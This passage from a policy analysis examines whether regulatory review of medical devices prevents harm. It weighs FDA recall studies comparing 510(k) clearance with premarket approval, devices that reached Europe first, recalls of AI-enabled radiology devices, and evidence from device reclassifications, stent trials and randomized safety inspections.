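Letting an outsider hold back a product is justified only if it prevents harm. Medical devices offer some of the best data on this, because the FDA publishes each device's route to market and any later recalls. Researchers can easily compare devices that went through premarket approval, the strict route, with those cleared through the lighter 510(k) route, but the results are hard to interpret.

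### Why the reviewed tier can look worse

Suppose that, without review, 10% of products in a high-risk tier and 3% of those in a low-risk tier would be defective. A regulator reviews only the high tier and halves its defect rate to 5%. The review has kept 50 defective products off the market for every 1,000 it covered, but someone who compared the two tiers might think it had failed, because the high tier's rate is still above the low tier's 3%.

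In this example, a review has to remove more than 70% of the defects before the high tier looks safer than the low one. In general, it has to remove a share greater than 1 − l/h, where h and l are the defect rates without review in the high and low tiers. The better legislators are at putting dangerous products in the high tier, the larger h is compared with l, and the larger the share of defects a review must remove before it looks useful.

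A fair test would compare the same products with and without review. Recall records rarely allow this, because each device went through only one route, which depended partly on its risk. This selection problem affects every study of recall rates to some degree.

### What a recall measures

In US law, a recall is a firm's removal or correction of a product that breaks the rules, so a software fix sent to hospitals can count as a recall. The FDA grades recalls from Class I, the most serious, to Class III, the reverse of its order for devices. A Class I recall means that the product has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, and "serious recall" here always means Class I. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014), deaths accompanied 25% of Class I recalls and 1% of a matched group of Class II recalls.

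A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault. If the stroke tool fails to send an alert, a radiologist may find the clot an hour later, and the hospital may never tell the maker. Doctors are more likely to report a pacemaker that stops. Suppose people eventually find 80% of defects in the high tier but only 40% in the low tier.

| Per 1,000 products | High tier, reviewed | Low tier, not reviewed |
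|---|---|---|
| Defective if nobody reviews them | 100 | 30 |
| Defective when sold | 50 | 30 |
| Defects that somebody finds after sale | 40 | 12 |

If every defect found leads to a recall, the high tier has more than three times as many recalls as the low tier, even though the review halved the high tier's defects.

The FDA's records suggest that attention from regulators and the press has a large effect on the number of recalls. Annual recalls rose by 97%, from 604 in 2003 to 1,190 in 2012. In 2010 the agency held public meetings about radiation from scanners and treatment machines, and the national press covered the subject. Recalls of radiology devices then rose from just over 100 a year to about 250, and some firms told the FDA that they had become more vigilant about reporting. Firms that inspectors had cited for failing to report or document recalls properly made up less than 2% of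 registered firms but accounted for more than half of the overall increase. Without those firms and the radiology devices, the increase was 27%.

An industry representative quoted in the Star Tribune's *FDA report shows medical device recalls climbing* also attributed the rise mainly to more active reporting by companies. The FDA and the industry both benefit from this explanation, because the alternative is that devices got worse, but the timing of the jump in radiology supports it.

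Some harmful products are not recalled for years, or ever. Kramer and colleagues describe the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart and that broke more often than expected. The FDA had collected 679 reports about it without identifying the problem. The recall came three years after approval, and three months after doctors had published a series of cases. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Essure, a sterilisation implant that its maker withdrew after safety concerns without a formal recall. A recall's class can also misrepresent the harm done. DePuy's metal-on-metal hip had only a Class II recall, but in their view it did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler that had the more serious Class I recall.

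### The routes behind 113 serious recalls

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined how the devices in 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. The FDA had judged that all of these devices could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) through premarket approval, and eight (7%) were exempt from review. They concluded that the regulatory process needed reform. In the same year the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended phasing out 510(k) clearance, but the FDA has kept it.

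The study's weakness is that it counts recalls but not devices. Far more devices use the 510(k) route, so most serious recalls would involve 510(k) devices even if both routes were equally safe. Of the devices that reached the market through either route in the following decade, about 1% had premarket approval. If the share was similar before, devices with premarket approval made up about 1% of devices but 19% of serious recalls, which is the opposite of what the headline figure suggests.

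Two rival analyses of nearly the same recalls tried to work out how often reviewed devices were recalled. Ralph Hall calculated that 99.6% of 19,873 submissions for 510(k) clearance had not led to a serious recall. The Battelle Memorial Institute, paid by the device makers' trade association AdvaMed, found serious recalls for 0.16% of 510(k) devices and 0.85% of devices with premarket approval.

Zuckerman (2011), in *Written Statement of Diana Zuckerman, PhD*, told a Senate committee that Hall and Battelle had both used denominators that were too large. Hall had counted submissions, including those for devices that the FDA refused or that nobody ever sold. Battelle had compared about five years of recalls with all the devices cleared since 1998, including many that had already left the market. Faults can also take years to surface. One recall in 2010 covered more than 70 million tubing sets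 and catheters, some made as early as 2000.

These objections are good reasons to distrust the very low recall rates that the industry quoted, but they give less support to the claim that the lighter route is more dangerous per device. To reverse Battelle's result, the error would have to inflate the number of 510(k) devices more than five times as much as the number of devices with premarket approval.

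Zuckerman's better argument, which does not depend on rates, asks why so many devices cleared by the lighter route turn out to be capable of killing people when that route is meant for devices of low or moderate risk. In 2010 Abbott recalled 359 million glucose test strips, which had come through 510(k), because a badly wrong reading could kill someone with diabetes. A maker could have predicted that danger before selling any strips. Thirteen of the 80 devices that came through 510(k) were in Class III, the highest-risk class, and nearly all of those were automated external defibrillators.

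This argument is about which tier a device belongs in, and it is strongest where the consequences of failure are obvious, as with a defibrillator that doesn't fire. But American law allows a device that could kill to be in Class II if special controls are enough to keep it safe. A serious recall shows that the controls failed to prevent one fault, but premarket approval might not have prevented it either.

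Hall judged that 48% of the serious recalls in his study involved problems that a review before sale could have found. Battelle attributed about half of recalls to faults in the design before sale, 29% to manufacturing and 6% to labelling. Kramer and colleagues call judgements like Hall's highly subjective. If the figures are roughly right, even a perfect review of designs would fail to prevent about half of these recalls. Premarket approval might prevent some of that half, because it includes a factory inspection and 510(k) clearance does not.

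### Recall risk after 510(k) clearance and premarket approval

Dubin and colleagues tested whether 510(k) devices have a higher risk of recall than devices that go through premarket approval, the stricter route. They included every device that came through either route from 2008 to 2017 and followed each one to the end of 2019, a period of two to 12 years.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
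|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a serious recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a serious recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Contrary to the study's hypothesis, devices that went through premarket approval had a higher risk of recall than 510(k) devices. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly devices in each group were first recalled, was 2.74 for any recall (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44) and 7.30 for serious recalls (4.39 to 12.13). Even so, 97% of all recalls involved 510(k) devices.

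This study is better than a count of recalls because it includes devices that were never recalled and adjusts for time on the market. It still doesn't measure the effect of review, because devices that need premarket approval keep people alive or sit inside their bodies, while most 510(k) devices do neither. The analysis adjusts for medical specialty, but specialty is a rough guide to danger, since an artificial heart valve and a blood pressure monitor both count as cardiovascular.

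A study by William Maisel, which Kramer and colleagues describe, shows more directly that the product itself influences recall rates. Among devices that had all gone through 510(k), those that sustain life were recalled more often, and the review route cannot explain the difference because it was the same for all of them. The higher recall rate after premarket approval could occur even if that review prevented no recalls. It could also occur if the review halved the number of serious recalls, in which case about 10% of the devices approved this way would have had a serious recall without it.

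Differences in how often faults are detected probably add to the gap in recall rates. Dubin and colleagues note that high-risk devices are more often subject to studies and surveillance after approval. They also could not adjust for how often doctors use each device, and a fault in a widely used device is more likely to be found.

The FDA's record-keeping also affects the comparison. When a maker changes a device that has premarket approval, it files a supplement, and any later recall counts against the original device. The Sprint Fidelis wire was one such change. A significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new clearance, and the changed version appears in the data as a new device. A single premarket approval entry can therefore represent a device that its maker has altered dozens of times, with a new chance of error each time.

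Somberg and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite result, reporting that 510(k) devices were twice as likely as those with premarket approval to have a serious recall. They counted nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval in nine years, of which 0.45%, or about 27, had a serious recall. Dubin and colleagues counted 310 in ten years, of which 16 had one. Dubin and colleagues suspect that Somberg's total included supplements, which may explain the opposite results. The two studies nearly agree about 510(k) devices, with serious recalls for a little under 1% in each, so their disagreement comes almost entirely from the number of devices with premarket approval.

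Neither count is quite fair, because some supplements only change a label and shouldn't count as devices, while others change the design as much as a new 510(k) would. On these rough figures, the two routes would have equal rates of serious recall if the fair number of approved devices were between 2,000 and 3,000. Which route has the higher rate can therefore depend on what counts as one device, so the comparison is a poor basis for deciding how strict a review should be.

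### Devices that reached Europe first

Another way to reduce the selection problem is to compare two regulators that review similar products. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (2016), Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues identified 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010. At that time, a device could be sold in the EU if it performed "as intended" and was likely to be safe (Medical Xpress, *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform*, 2016). They searched public databases for approvals, safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

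Of the 309 devices, 129 reached the EU first and the United States later, 77 reached the United States first, and 103 had no US approval. Hwang and colleagues counted the 103 as EU-first. Of the resulting 232 EU-first devices, 62 (27%) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 US-first devices (14%). The adjusted hazard ratio was 2.9 (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2), so it is fairly clear that EU-first devices had a higher rate of alerts and recalls, but not how much higher.

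This is stronger evidence for strict review than anything in the American comparisons, because every device in the study was sold in the EU and had a similar use. The researchers also adjusted for time, therapeutic area, regulatory route, company size and whether the device had approval only in the EU. But makers choose where to apply first. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, US approval lagged behind the EU's by a median of one month for devices that used 510(k) and 36 months for those that needed a new premarket approval. Makers of untried designs therefore have the most to gain by starting in Europe, and those designs probably have more faults wherever they are sold.

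The 103 devices without US approval are hard to interpret. Some makers may never have wanted to sell in the United States. Others may have stayed away because the FDA refused approval or because they expected it to, and strict review is meant to keep such devices out. Excluding all 103 from the comparison would hide that benefit, but including them would add devices whose absence from the US market has nothing to do with review.

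There is a little direct evidence about devices that the FDA refused. Kramer and colleagues cite a consultant, Ralph Jugo, who found five EU-approved devices that the FDA later rejected. He found no safety problems with them in reports from France, Germany or the United Kingdom, and concluded that the EU had approved them without extra risk to patients. Five devices are far too few to support that conclusion. Even if 40% of such devices went on to have a reported problem, a sample of five would show none about 8% of the time.

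Another consulting firm, also paid by AdvaMed, estimated that the EU had about 105 serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, close to the American number. It had records from only five member states, so it multiplied its count by 1.66 to cover the rest. The estimate also does not account for how many devices were on sale, and Kramer and colleagues note that the two systems may have different thresholds for issuing a recall.

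The European result may understate the difference in safety, because a device that few doctors use produces few reports, and Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors make little use of a device until trial results come out. He thought the EU was right to approve important new devices quickly, and that the FDA could be faster with those that have good early evidence. But he objected to the EU approving devices just as quickly when they had no substantial benefit to justify the risk to patients.

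The study covers devices approved under EU rules that no longer apply to new devices. The current regulation requires more clinical evidence and gives notified bodies more to check. The two systems the study compares differ both in who reviews a device and in what evidence its maker must show, so the hazard ratio cannot separate the effect of review by a public agency from the effect of requiring better trials.

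### AI devices

Most AI devices in the United States are for radiology. In Dubin and colleagues' data, radiology was the only specialty with a significantly higher recall risk than orthopaedics, the reference group. Recalls affected 16.1% of radiology devices, compared with 10.7% of orthopaedic devices. Serious recalls affected only six of the 3,565 radiology devices that came through 510(k). Some of the difference in recall risk may come from the scrutiny that began in 2010.

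Because nearly all AI devices share the 510(k) route, researchers can ask the narrower question of whether those with better evidence have fewer recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so there were fewer than 182 separate faults. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events.

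About 43% of the recall events came within 12 months of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Many AI devices are too new for later recalls to have happened, which could exaggerate the early share. However, a survival analysis that allows for short follow-up shows a similar pattern, with 3.4% of devices recalled within one year and 8.2% within five. If the risk had been constant, only about a fifth of the five-year total would have come in the first year.

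The five-year recall rate for AI devices is similar to the 7.4% that Maisel found for all 510(k) devices, though his data are older. On this evidence, AI devices are recalled about as often as other devices, but sooner.

Lee and colleagues also checked the FDA's public summary of each device for any clinical validation reported by its maker, meaning a test on patients or their data. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6).

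Listed companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to rushed launches. But large companies also sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault, and they have more staff to file the paperwork. If company type can be so strongly associated with recalls for reasons unrelated to safety, validation can be too, so the link between validation and recalls should be read with caution.

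Among devices recalled at least once, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, those tested on past data averaged 1.9, and those tested in a forward-looking study averaged 2.0. These averages are no evidence that forward-looking studies, which cost more, lead to fewer recalls than tests on past data, although few recalled devices had either kind of test.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which were recalled. The raw figures agree in direction with Lee and colleagues' results, but Ren, Zheng and colleagues also recorded whether each product was software alone or software built into hardware.

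| Type of AI device | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Hardware matters more than clinical evidence in these recall rates. For example, a company might sell a CT scanner with a built-in image-sharpening program without running a clinical study of that program, and the scanner's X-ray tube and moving table can fail. Another company might sell a program that looks for broken bones, which it tests on patients' scans and which has no hardware of its own to fail. Comparing devices with and without a clinical study may then largely mean comparing programs with scanners. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, and 27 of their 182 recall events involved physical or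 biochemical hazards, which software alone is unlikely to cause.

After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other features, the link between clinical evidence and recall became much weaker. The hazard ratio was 4.45 for products with hardware (interval 1.92 to 10.66) but only 1.39 for devices with missing information about clinical studies (0.84 to 3.52). They still count missing information as a risk factor, because they require only an 80% probability that a factor raises the risk. For a typical radiology product with hardware and no reported problems, they estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it has a clinical study and 4.9% if it has none. The intervals for these estimates overlap almost completely.

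The adjustment may go too far, however, because the model also includes problems that users or makers had reported after sale, such as wrong output. For example, doctors might report wrong answers from an untested program, leading the maker to recall it. The lack of testing would have caused the recall, but the model would attribute much of it to the reports. The effect of testing could therefore be larger than the adjusted figures imply, though probably smaller than the threefold difference in the raw ones.

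If the raw difference of about five percentage points were entirely due to clinical studies, roughly 20 more studies would prevent one recall. If the adjusted difference is right, it would take about 80 more studies to prevent one recall in the first year. Most of the prevented recalls would not be serious, but a study may also be worth having because it tells doctors how well the device works.

Clinical studies also vary widely in quality. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) supplied the list of devices that Ren and colleagues used. Thirteen of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Only four of these studies came with details of their design, one gave results by sex and two gave results by age. Recalls that follow poorly reported studies are weak evidence that good studies fail to prevent recalls.

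### Which faults a study could catch

The causes of recalls give some idea of what testing before sale could achieve. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined 162 recalls among 878 AI devices that had come through 510(k). Manufacturers attributed 42% of these recalls to software design, compared with 7% for other 510(k) devices, and were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls. A design fault exists before the first sale, so a test could in principle find it, but many software faults are unrelated to how well the AI reads an image. For example, a study of a program's accuracy on 300 old scans might never reveal that it sometimes attaches a result to the wrong patient's file, so finding that fault requires a software test.

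The most common problem Ren and colleagues found among recalled devices was in how people used them, which affected 12 of the 43. Accuracy tests on stored scans would also miss this, because no doctor takes part. A study in which radiologists use the program on their own patients would be more likely to find it. This argument for studies in real use does not depend on the disputed recall rates.

Tinglong Dai, a co-author of the study by Lee and colleagues, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The data don't support a claim that strong, because the researchers found an association and did not compare the same device with and without a clinical study. Dai's proposal is easier to defend. He suggests that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the device still has no public clinical data, no validation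 after sale and no proof that it works in real use. Lee and colleagues likewise suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

Such a rule would not delay the first sale, so patients would not wait longer for a useful program. But it would come too late for many faults, since 43% of recall events happened in the first year. If the FDA applied the rule to some types of AI device before others, researchers could compare recalls of the same types before and after the change. That would avoid much of the selection problem, provided the agency looked equally hard for faults in every type.

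## What happened when devices were moved to a lighter class

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class and leaves similar types where they are. Researchers can then compare the same type of device before and after the rules are loosened, which avoids much of the selection problem that affects comparisons of recall rates. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these moves to estimate how lighter review affects injuries, new products and prices.

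Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied two kinds of reclassification. In the first, the FDA on its own initiative moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. Their makers could then use 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. Firms in an industry survey put the average cost at $24 million for clearance and $75 million for approval. In the second, more than 100 types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, and their makers no longer needed any review before sale.

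### How the comparison works

Suppose injury reports about hospital beds rose from two a year before the FDA dropped its review to five a year afterwards, while reports about similar products that the FDA did not move rose from two to nine. Without the move, reports about beds would probably have reached nine as well. The estimated effect is the change for beds minus the change for the other products, or 3 − 7 = −4 reports a year, even though reports about beds rose. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the move.

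The FDA moved types in different years, so a simple analysis would sometimes compare a type that is moving now with one that moved five years ago and is still changing as a result. Rogers avoided this by building a separate dataset for each move, using only comparison types that did not move in that period. He then stacked the datasets and estimated one average effect. He used three comparison groups:

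- Matched types, meaning the two types that never moved and had the most similar averages over the previous five years. Rogers prefers this group.
- Types that treat similar conditions. The FDA moved daily-wear contact lenses, for example, but left extended-wear lenses in Class III.
- Types that the FDA moved in the same way, but only after the period he studied.

Trends in the two groups did not diverge before the moves. The timing of the moves also seems to have had little to do with market events. The FDA took about ten years to announce that it was moving contact lenses to a lighter class, largely because the data it needed were in manufacturers' confidential applications.

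### More products, and a mixed record on injuries

The table gives the estimates against matched types, per device type and year.

| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 12 more, from 8 | 10 more, from 16, but possibly by chance |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 3 more, from 1 | Makers no longer submit them |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | About 30% lower |
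| Reports of hospitalisation | 3.0 more than expected | 1.8 fewer than expected |
| Reports of death | 0.9 more, uncertain | 0.4 fewer, uncertain |

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by about 140% and submissions by about 315%. Firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by roughly 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. This suggests that the cost of premarket approval had kept many small firms out.

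After these moves, hospitalisations rose by an estimated three a year per device type relative to all three comparison groups, from an average of one every four years. These estimates are less reassuring than Rogers's conclusion that serious injuries did not change consistently. Only the matched comparison is precise enough to be statistically significant, but all three are significant under another standard estimation method, which Rogers reports in an appendix. An early summary, ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), stated plainly that hospitalisations had increased.

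Injuries may have risen without the devices becoming more dangerous, because a type with four times as many new products probably also has more users. Rogers could link only three of the twelve types to insurance records of how often doctors used them, too few to calculate injuries per use. So nobody knows whether a patient who received one of these devices faced a higher risk.

For moves from Class II to I, Rogers estimates that hospitalisations fell by 61–71% relative to the number expected without the move, as in the example of the beds. The estimated fall is 1.8 hospitalisations a year per type, which can't be a fall from the average before the moves because that was only 0.14. If 1.8 is 61–71% of the expected number, the expected number was between 2.5 and 2.9, and the actual number was about one. Reports about the deregulated types therefore rose severalfold, but much less than reports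 about the comparison types.

### Lawsuits instead of review

Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to makers' greater fear of lawsuits. Americans hurt by a product can sue its maker under state law. If the FDA has reviewed the device, however, the maker can sometimes argue that the federal decision overrides the state claim, a defence called preemption. In the 1990s this often worked for 510(k) devices as well as for those with premarket approval. The maker of a Class I device has no FDA decision on which to base this defence.

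On this account, moving a device from Class III to Class II leaves the defence in place, while moving it from Class II to Class I removes the defence and gives the maker a new reason to prevent injuries. The incentive is weaker for a firm with few assets. A company worth $2 million that causes $50 million of harm can lose only $2 million before it goes bankrupt, so it has little reason to spend more than that on safety.

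Rogers divided listed companies into three groups by size. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, the largest firms became more than 150% more likely to file a patent that mentioned safety. Smaller firms responded less, and serious injuries linked to their devices fell by less.

Rogers also looked at more than 200 device types that moved from Class II to Class I in 2015. By then the courts had already taken the defence away from the makers of most such devices, so the move barely changed their legal risk. If liability had caused the earlier improvement, the 2015 move should have produced none. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, life-threatening events or deaths, and no meaningful change in recalls over as long as eight years.

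A 1996 Supreme Court decision, *Medtronic v. Lohr*, complicates this account because it weakened the defence for Class II devices in the same year as the first large move to Class I. In slides for an earlier talk, Rogers states that only Class III devices kept the protection after 1996. Makers of hospital beds would then have lost most of that protection even if the beds had stayed in Class II. Liability could still explain why beds became safer than products that had always been in Class I, but the cause would be the court's decision rather than the end of FDA review.

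### The database that grew

In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Brookings Institution health policy researcher Matthew Fiedler raised a more basic problem. The FDA's public database of injury reports, called MAUDE, was expanding at the time. It has reports from hospitals and other facilities since 1991, from distributors and volunteers since 1993, and from manufacturers since August 1996, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)*. So the largest group of moves from Class II to Class I coincided with the addition of a major new source of reports.

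An increase in the database's coverage could produce a misleading estimate. Suppose that beds injure 10 people a year and a comparison product injures 30. If the database contains 2% of injuries, it shows 0.2 reports a year for beds and 0.6 for the other product. Both numbers are close to zero, so the products look alike. If coverage then rises to 40%, the numbers become 4 and 12. The difference-in-differences estimate is 3.8 − 11.4, or 7.6 fewer reports a year for beds, although neither product has become safer. Fiedler notes that the similar trends before the moves are also weak reassurance, because the numbers were so small.

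Rogers gives several replies:

- Reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison types. This is his best reply, because their coverage did not jump in 1996. But distributors and volunteers had been in the database for only three to five years before the moves.
- For 15 types that he could link to insurance records, injuries per procedure fell at least as clearly as the raw numbers. This deals with changes in how often doctors used the devices, but the injuries still come from the same database.
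- Recalls of the deregulated types fell to about half those of the comparison types. The gap opened only about seven years after the moves, which Rogers attributes to the time that safer designs take to reach the market. The recall data begin in 2000, so nobody can check whether the two groups were alike before the moves.
- Reports did not change after the 2015 moves, so dropping a review does not by itself make makers report less.

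The last reply does not answer Fiedler's point, which is about a change in the database in the 1990s, not a change in makers' habits after deregulation. The database's coverage did not expand in the same way in 2015. If the 1990s expansion produced the earlier improvement, the devices moved in 2015 should show no improvement, and they show none. The liability explanation predicts the same result, so the 2015 evidence doesn't favor either explanation over the other.

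Fiedler also suggested using injury reports from before MAUDE. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* include reports the agency received through an older system from 1984 to 1996. Rogers's series starts in 1992, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with the older reports.

The 2015 result is useful whatever caused the earlier pattern. The FDA stopped reviewing more than 200 types of low-risk device, and Rogers could not detect any increase in harm. This suggests that some reviews were unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that ending them makes products safer.

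### Which devices the results apply to

Fiedler's other main objection is that the FDA did not choose device types at random. The types it moved out of Class III were very different from those that stayed. None of the twelve sustained life, but many other Class III devices do. In 1998, a Class II type could move to a lighter class only if there had been no recent reports of deaths. Rogers accepts that his estimates apply to the less risky types within each class.

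In a 2023 brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours less regulation, Rogers suggested that the benefits might extend to some 2,500 device types then in Class II. The 2025 version is more cautious and makes the result depend on a product's maturity. When a device type is new, testing before sale may reveal unknown ways it can fail. After decades of use, makers and regulators know the common failures and can write standards against them, so a review of each new model finds less.

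Rogers measured maturity as the number of years between a type's first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, whichever came first, and its move to a lower class. He then tested whether older types had better safety outcomes, measured by serious injuries as a share of all reports. For moves from Class III to II, each extra year of age lowered this share by about half a percentage point, and the estimated effect on safety was zero at about 30 years. By this estimate, the share would be about 10 points higher than expected for a type that moved after 10 years and about 5 points lower for one that moved after 40. For moves from Class II to I, the estimated effect was zero at about 63 years but changed little with age, so the share for a type that moved after 20 years would be only about one point higher than expected.

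These thresholds are too rough to use as a rule. The 30-year figure comes from 25 device types, including some that the FDA moved at a company's request. A language model supplied many of the starting dates, and in a check they correlated at 0.76 with dates that Rogers himself had found. The share of serious injuries can also fall because people report more minor problems.

Rogers notes that over 80% of current Class III types are more than 30 years old, and he regards them as candidates for lighter rules. But a product's age indicates how well people understand its failures, not how severe they are. Surgeons have known for decades how heart valves fail, but a patient can still die when one does.

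### What testing was worth for stents

Rogers roughly weighs the effects of a move from Class III to II, setting about one extra death a year per device type, valued at $10 million, against $32 million a year in new patents. The change in deaths could plausibly range from a slight decrease to an increase of more than two a year. Fiedler questions how Rogers converted patent values into benefits for society, because Rogers counted a fifth of their market value and left out the cost of research. Rogers also gives no value to what doctors learn from the tests that premarket approval requires.

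Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated that value for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open the heart's arteries, using monthly records of prices and use from nearly 800 hospitals in the United States and five European countries between 2004 and 2013. The typical published evidence before a stent went on sale was one trial with 280 patients in Europe and two trials with 1,313 patients in total in the United States. In an average month, European doctors could choose among 39 stents and American doctors among 11. Stents sold in both places reached Europe ten months earlier on average.

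Some stents already on sale in Europe were also going through American trials, while others were not. As the trials progressed, European doctors' use of the stents being tested increased and became steadier. Neither happened with the other stents, even though doctors were using them every day. Grennan and Town concluded that doctors learned from the trials but almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient got and what happened next.

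They then built a model in which longer trials make doctors more certain about a stent but delay it and cost its maker $1.6 million a month. The total benefit to patients and makers, after costs, was greatest when trials were 16 to 17 months longer than European rules required. Trials of that length would have raised the benefit in Europe by roughly 3–7%, or less than half that if Europe could keep learning from American trials. The American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. If the United States had lowered its testing to the European level, Europe would have lost 6.4% of the benefit.

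The best length of testing depends heavily on how much new products vary in quality. With half the variation, extra testing brought almost no gain. With twice the variation, the gain rose to between 10% and 14%. This fits Rogers's idea that review is worth more for immature products, and it comes from different data that do not depend on injury reports.

The model measures quality mostly by doctors' choices, which matched the trial results fairly well. Because both systems required similar basic safety checks, the model cannot show what would happen without such checks. It also leaves out how longer trials affect whether firms develop new stents, which is where Rogers found the largest gains from lighter rules. On a London School of Economics blog, Grennan and Town called Europe's stricter new rules a step in the right direction for stents but urged caution in applying the result to other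 products.

### Old categories with new AI inside

Rogers measures a product's age by the age of its type. Software that marks suspicious spots on scans is an established type, so a new program of this kind would be credited with the record of earlier ones. But its technology may be completely different. In its comments on the petition to exempt radiology AI from review, RSNA warned that the exemption would cover entirely new products with novel designs and data sources. It added that developers had trained most medical imaging models only on past data, and that trials on new patients were still relatively rare.

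Regulators are still working out what to test for some AI devices. In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). A product is immature while its regulator is still asking these questions, even if the first device of its type went on sale long ago.

If a maker retrains its program every few months, users have only a few months of experience with the current version, even if the program has been on the market for ten years. How often users still find new kinds of failure might be a better measure of maturity than age, and the stopping rule from Li, Hays and colleagues could help track this.

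Liability is also a doubtful substitute for reviewing new AI products. Johnson (2026) concluded in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* that patients harmed by some devices in an FDA programme for novel devices probably have limited remedies in court because of preemption. Rogers notes that courts still often accept preemption as a defence for Class II devices when the FDA has written special controls for them. The stroke tool's type has such controls, and the petition would have kept them while dropping the review of most new products. Makers might then have avoided review and still had some protection from lawsuits, though courts would have had to decide whether that protection applied.

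Even without preemption, patients can sue only if they find out that software contributed to their injury, and a start-up may have too little money to pay them. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to check their products. He expects lawsuits to be a weaker substitute for review outside the United States, where damages are often lower.

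Monitoring after sale may be more promising. In Grennan and Town's model, if doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, no trials beyond the old European requirement would be needed, and the benefit would be up to 18% greater than under the best policy that relies on trials alone. Software makes this kind of learning easier, since a hospital could record each alert and compare it with the final diagnosis. But according to Becker's Hospital Review, the FDA refused the radiology petition partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale. A regulator that wants to replace a review with monitoring could first run both for a year or two and check whether monitoring finds the faults that reviewers find.

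## Experiments on inspections and independent auditors

Workplace inspectors in the United States and researchers working with a pollution regulator in India have used random selection, so their results come closest to showing the effect of an outside check by itself. The FDA does not choose at random which devices to review, so every study of its rules has to account for existing differences between the devices.

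### Surprise visits to American workplaces

Between 1996 and 2006, California safety inspectors chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. After the inspections, injury claims fell by about 9% relative to the matched workplaces, and the cost of the claims fell by 26%. The larger fall in cost may mean that severe injuries fell most, though a few expensive claims can have a large effect on the cost figure. The study found no loss of sales or jobs at the inspected firms, and they were no more likely to close.

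The US Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates this evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors had drawn the 409 inspected workplaces, so they built the comparison group themselves. That group may include workplaces that inspectors drew and then skipped.

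The same researchers did have the list for a later study. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ranked workplaces every year by their reported injury rates. Most local offices could not inspect every workplace near the top, so software chose some at random. Inspectors arrived without warning, walked through the site and usually fined the employer for any breaches they found.

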